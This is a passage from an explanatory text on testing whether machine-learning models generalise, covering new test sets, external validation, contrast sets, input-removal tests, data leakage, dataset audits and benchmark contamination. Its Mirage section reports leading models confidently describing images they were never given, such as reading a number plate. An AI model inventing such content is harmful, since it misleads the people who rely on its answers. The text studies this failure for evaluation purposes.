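The whole set of attempts cost more than \$220,000. The scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because some attempts may have failed only at writing the proof in Lean, which can be far harder than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

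These five results are the clearest evidence here that a model can go beyond its data. No one knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so Astra can't have memorised one. On a first look, Bloom also thinks that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments, as do its four solutions to problem 126. That would be surprising if the model were reproducing a single partly memorised text.

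But a solution can be new without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians often solve open problems by combining known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method. A model trained on most of the literature is well placed to find such changes. Experts may need a long time to judge how original these proofs are.

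Astra also got feedback that many systems lack in use. It could run its proofs through Lean, see where they failed and keep trying for hours. An ARC-AGI-3 game likewise responds to every move. A model that answers a question about an unfamiliar X-ray usually gets no such feedback before a doctor reads the answer, so success at games and proofs is weak evidence that a model will do well on such questions.

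By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 isn't comparable with Astra's official score of two, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, and leaves out failed attempts. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a training cutoff before the first of these solutions appeared. Later models may have been trained on them, so only the problems still unsolved at a model's cutoff will fairly test whether it can go beyond its training data.

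## Which tests show whether a system generalises?

Mathematicians can test a model on unsolved problems, but X-rays and photographs of animals have no equivalent. For most systems, developers have to collect new data, edit existing data or remove part of the input. Passing one of these tests rules out only the shortcuts that would have made the system fail it.

### A new test set from the same recipe

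For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures and kept the designs that scored well, so they may have gradually fitted their methods to those particular pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels under the original instructions.

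Every classifier did worse on it. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the rates on the sources behind them. The last part is sampling error in the new set, which with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way. The first part is the effect of tuning to the old pictures. If that were the main cause, newer classifiers should have lost more than older ones, because their designers had more chances to tune. In fact they lost slightly less. The ranking barely changed, and the scores lay close to a line:

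$$\text{new accuracy}\approx1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

The remaining explanation is a difference between the sources of the pictures. The new pictures were apparently a little harder, even though the team had tried to copy the original collection method exactly. When the team kept only the easiest pictures from its pool, scores returned almost to their original level.

A classifier that keeps its score on a new test set drawn from the same source as the old one has not overfitted to the old test pictures. It could still rely on any shortcut that works on pictures from that source.

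### Data from new places

*External validation* means testing on data from a source that supplied no training examples, as Zech's team did with the Indiana X-rays. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets for this purpose, with shifts between hospitals, cameras, countries and periods. One of them is Camelyon17, the tissue slides that Li's team also used. Networks trained on slides from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other images from those hospitals and 70.3% of images from a new one. The score at the new hospital also varied a lot between networks trained with different random seeds.

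A system trained on data from many sites can still fail at a new one. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, cite a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on pictures from its training domain, but as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. *When AI results cannot be generalized* describes a similar result in psychiatry by Chekroud and colleagues. Within one dataset, their models were extremely good at predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to medication, but in independent trials they did no better than chance.

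A model may do worse at a new site because it generalises poorly, because the cases there are harder, or because the staff label them differently. Training a second model on some of the new site's own data helps to separate these causes, and WILDS includes comparisons of this kind. If the second model does much better there, the cases aren't too hard, and the first model is missing something it could have learned. If both do badly, harder cases or inconsistent labels are more likely.

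Passing a test at a new site shows that a model doesn't depend on cues found only at the old sites. It may still depend on cues that both places share, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in DeGrave's data. A pass is also little evidence of how the model will perform at a third site. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only true test for a particular use is data from that use, and they recommend hosted tools that let people try a published model on their own labelled pictures. This is sound advice for people who have labelled pictures, but those who want a model so they can avoid labelling will still need to label some.

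### Small edits that change the answer

To build a *contrast set*, someone who knows the task makes small edits to test items that change the correct answer, whereas adding a distractor does not change it. For example, "I would happily watch this film again" might become "I would never watch this film again". A model that judges reviews by some other part of the text, such as the director's name, will give both versions the same answer.

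*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets written by experts for ten language datasets. It measures *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. If each set has one original and one edit with the opposite answer, a model that gives the same answer to both is right half the time but has a consistency of zero.

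| Task | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is this sentence true of these two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People did about as well on the edited reviews as on the originals, so the edits hadn't made them confusing. On the photographs, the model's 76.4% had come mostly from something other than the details the experts changed.

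High consistency is good evidence that a model responds to those details, because a rule based on the unchanged parts can't produce it. But the experts edit only what they think of, and they start from existing test items, so a film-review model could pass and still fail on restaurant reviews. The method is also harder to apply to images, because editing an image of a healthy lung to show disease takes more work than changing a word.

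### Taking away the image

A more drastic edit removes the part of the input that should matter. If a system needs an image to answer a question, its accuracy without the image should fall to the level of guessing.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to leading models without any pictures. On average, every model described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. The researchers call these invented images mirages. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of mirages to 90–100% for most models.

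The fact that a model invents missing pictures doesn't show how it answers when it has one, so the researchers ran four models on six standard sets of questions, with and without images. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy with images. The table covers three of the models on questions about microscope images (MicroVQA), medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) and university subjects (MMMU-Pro). The accuracies without images come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

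| Questions | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | With images, "cleaned" set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
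| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

The paper's headline measure is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA this is 71%. But the questions are multiple choice, and with five options blind guessing gets 20%. A fairer ratio subtracts the guesses from both numbers:

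$$\frac{43.8-20}{61.5-20}\approx57\%$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction lowers the ratio from 47% to 25%. These models get a good deal of their accuracy from the text alone, though less than the headline figure suggests. The paper also claims that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark. By its own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where images added 36.7 and 39.9 points, more than the model scored without them.

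The last column of the table comes from a remedy called B-Clean. It deletes every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each set. It also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, all three would miss only 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions, so B-Clean would delete nearly half of a set even if the text contained no clues.

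This also explains how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing. When a model can't interpret an image, it may give the answer it would have given from the text alone, and B-Clean has already removed the questions where that answer was right. The low scores therefore understate how well the models use images, and Asadi and colleagues warn against reading them as absolute measures.

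Another experiment tested whether a model needs the images to answer questions in ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This proves that a system can score highly on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays. It isn't evidence of medical skill, because the model had trained on the benchmark's question patterns and the radiologists hadn't.

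To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention of the missing image, so this check can miss such questions.

None of these experiments shows that a model ignores an image that is present, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to test for this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, then looking for signs of mirage-like answers in the model's internal values. The comparison is only a proxy, because a model could guess the answer from the text and also confirm it in the picture. A more direct test is to substitute a picture that changes the correct answer. If the model keeps its old answer, it isn't using the picture for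 that question.

### Taking away the instructions

Researchers used similar tests on Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychological experiments. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a written record of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They reported in 2025 that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models of each task and also generalised to new tasks.

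Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, picked the four tasks on which Centaur did best and changed its input in three ways. They removed the task instructions, kept only the participant's past key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. They scored the predictions by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the participant's actual choice.

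Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed or replaced the instructions, and on two when they left only the key presses. It did best with the original input in every case, so it was using some of the information they removed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The tests do not support so strong a conclusion. With the instructions removed, the record still describes each trial, for example a tree with a certain number of leaves, the key that the participant pressed and the points that followed. A careful reader could work out most of the task from that. The order to output J is a poor test because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record shows participants pressing other keys after supposedly receiving the order, so Centaur is right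 to ignore it. The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss, although people have habits that a good predictor should use.

Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the critique when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that the results on four tasks "shift the burden of proof" but don't refute the wider programme.

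Other studies of Centaur give mixed evidence. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the past choices were missing. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did on a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data.

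Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information in finer steps. In one version, they kept the form of each trial but used generic wording in place of the details of what participants saw and what results they got. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Some of that loss may come from the strange wording, which was not in the training data, but the result is still evidence against the idea that such models use only past choices. The four tasks in the original critique were the ones on which Centaur performed best, and may not be typical.

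Even a clean removal test on a trained network can understate how much an input matters to the behaviour being predicted. Xie (2026) demonstrates this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* with simulated players who choose between four slot machines whose payouts drift. In one version, the players choose by past winnings alone, apart from some random picks, so winnings certainly matter. Xie trained networks to predict the choices, then replaced the winnings in each player's record with another player's, leaving the choices unchanged. A transformer's average loss rose by only 0.08, while the loss for the players' true rule rose by 2.07.

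The transformer could manage without the right winnings because the choices partly reveal them. Somebody who keeps returning to one machine has probably been winning on it. The small rise is therefore evidence about the transformer, and it would be badly wrong to infer from it that the players hardly cared about winning. Likewise, if Centaur predicts people from their past choices, it doesn't follow that people ignore the task.

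Xie also separates two experiments that are easy to confuse. Training a new model without an input, as with the text-only model for chest X-rays, measures how much the remaining inputs can predict. Changing an input to a finished model, as in sending GPT-5.1 questions without their images, measures how much that model depends on the input.

### Does a good ordinary score predict a good score elsewhere?

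All these tests cost more than an i.i.d. test, so it would be convenient if the i.i.d. score were enough to pick the best model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often is. They compared many models on ordinary and shifted versions of several tasks, including photographs, satellite images and wildlife cameras. After a standard rescaling, the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line:

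$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The relation held across network designs, training settings and amounts of data, but it was weaker for some artificial distortions and for the Camelyon17 slides.

A line of this kind is compatible with the wildlife-camera network's sharp drop in score, because every model can lose many points at a new site while their ranking stays the same. A developer can then use the i.i.d. score to choose which model to take to the new site, but not to judge whether any of them will be good enough there.

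Testing models on new participants from familiar experiments sometimes doesn't show how they will perform on new experiments. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants from the experiments in Psych-101, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. All 14 of their trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

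Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a less comforting explanation for the straight lines in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* If a cue agrees with the answer 95% of the time in training and 90% in the test, a model that uses it will tend to do well on both. They argue that most popular benchmarks have mild shifts like this, and that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies is itself a warning that a benchmark can't detect reliance on spurious features. This may also explain why ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods in DomainBed.

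Even when a benchmark includes harmful shifts, its average score can obscure them. As an invented example, suppose a developer compares three models on patients from a new hospital, where 800 patients are typical and a cue is misleading for the other 200.

| Model | Ordinary test (%) | Typical patients (%) | Exceptions (%) | All patients at the new hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 76.0 |
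| B | 85 | 86 | 50 | 78.8 |
| C | 90 | 92 | 40 | 81.6 |

The values in the first and last columns rise together, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Model C looks best in both columns but does worst on the 200 exceptions.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes OODSelect, a method that searches shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test data. According to MIT News's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (2026), some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

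A search through thousands of examples will turn up some unfavourable subset by chance, so a subset is convincing only if the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. OODSelect also needs many trained models and a labelled test set. It can find a subset whose results are obscured by the average, but a person still has to work out what the patients in that subset have in common.

### Heat maps

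Heat maps seem to offer an easier way to find a spurious feature. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for "pneumonia" and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map shows

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A pixel is bright on the map if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. Researchers used similar maps to find the photographer's tag on the horse pictures and the letters on X-rays.

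Those cues were each in a particular part of the image, but a difference in sharpness, like the one in COVIDx, affects every pixel, including those of the lungs. A saliency map that highlights the lungs could therefore reassure a radiologist even if the model is relying on sharpness rather than signs of disease.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a network's output reveal a spurious cue to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted cues in training images, such as a tag, a stripe or a blur, so that they knew what the resulting networks relied on. They tested heat maps, methods that measure a network's response to a named concept, and methods that list the most influential training examples. None was effective for unknown cues, and a blurred background was especially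 hard to detect. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a planted cue when it didn't.

A clean heat map is therefore very weak evidence that a network isn't using a shortcut, but a suspicious one is a good reason to edit the image and see whether the network's answer changes, as DeGrave's team did when they swapped the markers on their X-rays.

### A test plan for a chest X-ray classifier

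Suppose a network that detects pneumonia was trained on chest X-rays from hospitals A and B, and hospital C wants to use it to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The plan below starts with tests that need no X-rays from C, because if the network fails them, there is no need to collect any. All the scores are invented.

1. **Score A and B separately.** Suppose the AUC is 0.92 on the pooled test films, 0.81 at A and 0.79 at B. The pooled figure is inflated by comparisons between hospitals, as in Zech's study, and the developer should discard it. If all three were about 0.80, the network might still use cues within each hospital.

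2. **Train a second network on films with the lungs covered.** An AUC near 0.5 means that this network found no usable cue in the markers, borders or posture. An AUC of 0.70 means that a shortcut is available there. It doesn't yet show that the original network takes it.

3. **Swap everything outside the lungs.** Take a film with pneumonia and one without, exchange their surroundings and give both to the original network. If its scores follow the surroundings, it has learned the shortcut and needs retraining before any further tests. The developer should also swap surroundings between films with the same diagnosis, since the joins alone may disturb the network.

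4. **Use pairs of films of the same patient.** One film shows pneumonia and the other, from the same scanner, shows the lungs after recovery. This is a contrast set that needs no artificial editing. Suppose the network gets 80% of the films right but both films in only 62% of the pairs. Out of 100 pairs, it then gave the same answer to both films in 36, so it is often responding to something that didn't change when the patient recovered.

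5. **Look at heat maps with a radiologist.** Any odd bright region goes back to step 3 as a new edit. If nothing looks odd, the developer has learned very little.

6. **Score subgroups.** Split the films by scanner, beam direction, sex and age, much as the Warwick team split tumours by their other traits. An AUC of 0.80 overall but 0.62 among patients who were well enough to stand would suggest that the network detects how ill people are more than it detects pneumonia. Equal scores rule this out only for the groups on the list.

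7. **Test the unchanged network at hospital C.** The number of films with pneumonia limits what this can show. If the network detects 90% of cases, the margin of error is about nine points either way with 39 cases, the number in Zech's Indiana data, and about three with 400. If the AUC drops to 0.68, a second model trained on some of C's films can indicate whether the cases there are harder. If it holds at 0.80, the network ranks C's patients about as well as those at A and B, but its alarms may still be less useful. With 90% of cases detected and 10% false alarms among healthy patients, 82% of alarms are correct where 34.2% of films show pneumonia, and only 10% where 1.2% do.

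8. **Run it silently at C for some months.** The network scores every new film, nobody acts on the scores, and staff compare them later with the final diagnoses. This includes the blurred, rotated and mislabelled films that a tidy test set leaves out. If accuracy falls after the hospital replaces a scanner, the earlier pass applied only to the old one. A silent run can't show how radiologists will behave once they see the scores, for instance whether they will read the films at the bottom of the list less carefully.

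## How should data be collected, split and recorded?

The test plan for the X-ray classifier works only if somebody recorded which patient, scanner and hospital each film came from. Without those records, the developer can't separate training films from test films properly, and the network may score highly only because it was trained on other films of the same patients.

### Splitting by patient, site or date

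The easiest way to split a dataset is at random, one item at a time. This works if the items are unrelated, but medical datasets often contain several X-rays of the same patient. Suppose 100 patients have ten X-rays each, half of the patients have a disease, and all of a patient's X-rays have the same label. The developer picks 800 X-rays at random for training and keeps the other 200 for testing. On average, the patient in a test X-ray has about seven other X-rays in the training set. A network that recognises the patient, perhaps by the shape of the ribs or a pacemaker, can repeat the label it memorised.

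The table gives the accuracy of four hypothetical networks under this split and under one that puts all of a patient's films in the same set.

| Network | Random split (%) | Split by patient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every patient it has seen, can't see the disease | 100 | 50 |
| Recognises 60% of films of patients it has seen, guesses the rest | 80 | 50 |
| Recognises 60%, and judges the rest by signs of disease with 70% accuracy | 88 | 70 |
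| Never recognises a patient, judges all films by signs of disease with 70% accuracy | 70 | 70 |

The random split ranks the second network, which has learned nothing about the disease, above the fourth. Even with only two films per patient, a test patient's other film is in the training set 80% of the time, so a network that recognizes every patient it was trained on and guesses on the rest scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

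This mistake occurs in published work. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in its training and test sets.

How to split the data depends on what the developer wants to claim. A split by patient supports a claim about new patients at the same hospital. For a claim about new hospitals, the developer can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. This is a form of external validation that needs no extra data. For a claim about the future, all the test cases should be later than the training cases. The validation data used to choose a model should be split off in the same way, or the developer will favor networks that memorize individual patients.

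Grouped splits reveal how uncertain the scores already were. In the example, the 200 test films now come from only 20 patients. If a network tends to get all of a patient's films right or all of them wrong, the margin of error around a score of 70% is about 20 points either way, compared with about six for 200 unrelated films.

The groups aren't always obvious. Proteins from the same family resemble each other, so a random split can overstate how well a model predicts the function of a new kind of protein. Kapoor and Narayanan say the general problem is hard because researchers often don't know how their examples depend on one another.

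### Leakage

Patients who appear on both sides of a split are one source of *leakage*. Leakage is information in the training data or inputs that would not be available in real use and that inflates the test score. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight forms of leakage, and some of the examples in this table are theirs.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer scores the model on its own training examples. |
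| Processing before the split | The developer duplicates rare examples to balance the data and then splits it, so copies of one example land on both sides. |
| Choosing features on all the data | From thousands of blood measurements, the developer keeps the few that best match the diagnosis, counting the test patients. |
| Duplicates | A collection contains the same photograph twice, once on each side of the split. |
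| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. |
| Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast next year's events trains on data from after the test period. |
| Dependent examples | The same patient is in both sets. |
| Biased test sample | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest. |

A developer can prevent several kinds of data leakage by splitting the data before doing anything else to it. For example, balancing the groups in the training set is harmless if the test examples have already been set aside. Illegitimate features are harder to catch because no program can tell that a drug was prescribed because of the diagnosis, so a person has to know what information the model will have when somebody uses it.

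A biased test sample counts as leakage only in a broad sense, since a model can benefit from an easy test without receiving any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include it as a type of leakage because, like the other types, it makes a model look better than it will be in use. They give Zech's pneumonia detectors as a subtle example.

One survey found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. A later version of the list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers as of May 2024. A review of satellite imaging found problems in all 17 papers it examined, and a review of legal research found them in 156 of 171.

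These totals don't show how common leakage is in science generally, because they cover only fields where someone looked for errors. On the other hand, most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they will have missed some cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research that predicts civil wars from facts such as a country's wealth and form of government, to see how much leakage can change a result. They found 12 papers that had a proper test and published all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and no errors in the other eight.

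One of the four papers used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. The other three had problems with *imputation*, which fills gaps in a table with estimates based on the rest of the table. Imputing the training and test data together can leak information from one to the other through the filled-in values. After correction, the complex models in three papers did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, by Wang, their lead over logistic regression in AUC (the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks) fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

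The two researchers propose that scientists fill in a *model info sheet* of 21 questions, in which they explain why the training and test data are separate, why each feature is legitimate and why the test set matches the claim. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four papers. But it depends on scientists answering honestly and competently, and readers can't check the answers without the code and data.

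### Recording who, where and with what instrument

A proper split needs a record of each example's source, and the same records can help a developer find shortcuts before training a model. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for doing this with medical images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The method gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the hospital, two scores.

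*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. If $A$ is the attribute and $Y$ the label, it is their mutual information,

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the attribute is known. Suppose half of the lesions in a set of skin photographs are malignant, and a ruler is visible beside 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones. The uncertainty is 1 bit for someone who hasn't looked for the ruler and about 0.72 bits for someone who has, so the utility is 0.28. If rulers were equally common beside both kinds of lesion, it would be zero.

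*Detectability* measures how easily a model can recover the attribute from the input. A hospital's name may predict the diagnosis very well, but an image classifier can exploit it only if the hospital leaves some trace in the picture. The procedure is:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute from the image, then record its predictions on the part left out.
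3. Repeat this until every image has a prediction $\hat A$.
4. Compute the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat A$, rescaled so that 1 means perfect recovery.

A network can seem to detect an attribute that isn't in the picture. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact", a tag they assigned randomly to skin images, but more often to those of malignant lesions, without changing the images. Networks predicted the tag well above chance because they could recognise signs of malignancy and infer the tag from those. When the researchers measured predictions only among lesions with the same diagnosis, the tag no longer appeared detectable. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an image.

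It doesn't do this when the input comes before the outcome, as in predicting which intensive-care patients will die. Looking only at patients who died can create a link between causes of death that are otherwise unrelated. For example, if either an injury or a disease can be fatal, a patient who died without an injury is more likely to have had the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. The task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

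| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a photograph has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the photograph came from, and some clinics see more cancer than others. The networks could recover the original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the camera or clinic must have left other traces. The networks could also detect skin colour moderately well, but skin colour alone did not help a model predict the label in this dataset.

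Even a utility of 0.05 would mean, in the invented ruler example, that rulers appear beside 63% of malignant lesions and 37% of benign ones. To estimate how much harm such a link could do, the team gave the images an artificial mark that any network could detect and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the mark always disagreed. When the mark's utility matched that of the worst real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit on the harm, since no real clinic would have photographs in which the cue is wrong every time.

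Rulers don't appear in the ISIC table because Pavlak and colleagues had no record of which pictures contained one. Other researchers had published that record for HAM10000, an older collection from two sites. Among the HAM10000 attributes without clinical relevance, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and the ink that doctors use to mark lesions. G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody recorded, so if rulers also predict cancer in ISIC 2019, it could detect this only indirectly, for instance if clinics that used rulers also used a particular camera.

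The method would also miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, like the numbers in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR problem, because it scores one attribute at a time. In the skin analysis, Drenkow and colleagues left out images with any missing records, although a missing record can itself be a cue. In their audit of data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading.

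A core feature should also score highly on both measures, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether each attribute on the list is spurious. Like the experiment that trained a network on films with the lungs covered, the audit shows that a shortcut is available but not that a particular model uses it.

Developers should keep more information about each example than they expect to need, including a patient code, the site, the device and its settings, the date, and who assigned the label. These details are easy to record during collection but can be hard to recover later. Developers should usually exclude them from the model's inputs.

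### Adding variation on purpose

The direct remedy for a known misleading cue is to collect examples that break its link with the label. For text, people can write *counterfactual examples* by editing training examples just enough to change the correct answer. These resemble contrast sets, but the developer uses them for training as well as testing.

Suppose a model has learned that reviews of horror films are negative. An editor rewrites each review to express the opposite opinion without changing the film's genre. Across the originals and rewrites, "horror" appears in exactly as many positive reviews as negative ones, so it has no utility for predicting the sentiment. The same is true of every other feature the editor leaves alone, including those nobody thought of, which makes the method more powerful than correcting cues one by one.

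But the edits can create new cues. If most editors turn praise into criticism by adding "not", "not" becomes a better predictor of criticism than before. Editors also tend to change the most obvious words, and a model may learn to rely on those words and ignore subtler evidence.

Results from training on counterfactual examples are mixed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that classifiers trained on ordinary film reviews did badly on rewritten ones, while those trained on both kinds did well on both. The rewritten test reviews came from the same process as the rewritten training reviews, which makes this result less impressive. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, studied natural language inference,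 the task in McCoy's experiments. They found that models trained with counterfactual examples generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

For images and robots, it is often easier to vary the circumstances of data collection. A hospital with two equivalent scanners could assign patients to them by coin toss for a month. Sick patients would then be equally likely to be scanned on either machine, so the scanner would no longer predict the diagnosis. Rebalancing groups during training has a similar aim, but it can only reuse exceptions to the pattern that are already in the data, while collecting new data adds new ones.

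The CoinRun agents are good evidence for varying spurious features in the training data, since moving the coin in a small share of levels helped a lot, but the maze agents needed much more variation. Varying one feature also leaves other cues in place, as DeGrave's team found with the Spanish X-rays. Some features can't be randomized at all, such as which hospital has more pneumonia.

### Contamination in tests of language models

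Language model developers have to keep test questions out of training data that nobody can read in full. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. There are three common defences, and each misses some contamination.

- **Overlap searches.** The developer searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but can miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that explains the answer. Outsiders can't repeat the search if the company keeps its training data secret.
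- **Private test sets.** The owner doesn't publish the questions, as with the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Outsiders then can't check them for mistakes, and a company can still train its model on similar problems. Testing a model over the internet also means sending the questions to the company that runs it.
- **Problems dated after training.** This rules out memorised solutions, but the supply of safe problems shrinks with each new model, as with the Erdős conjectures. New questions can also be old ones in disguise, and a change in difficulty from one year to the next makes scores hard to compare.

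Test owners can also mark their files with a *canary string*, a unique piece of text showing that the file should be excluded from training. It works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string, and if developers filter for it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a programming benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests reject correct answers and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two problems can partly conceal each other.

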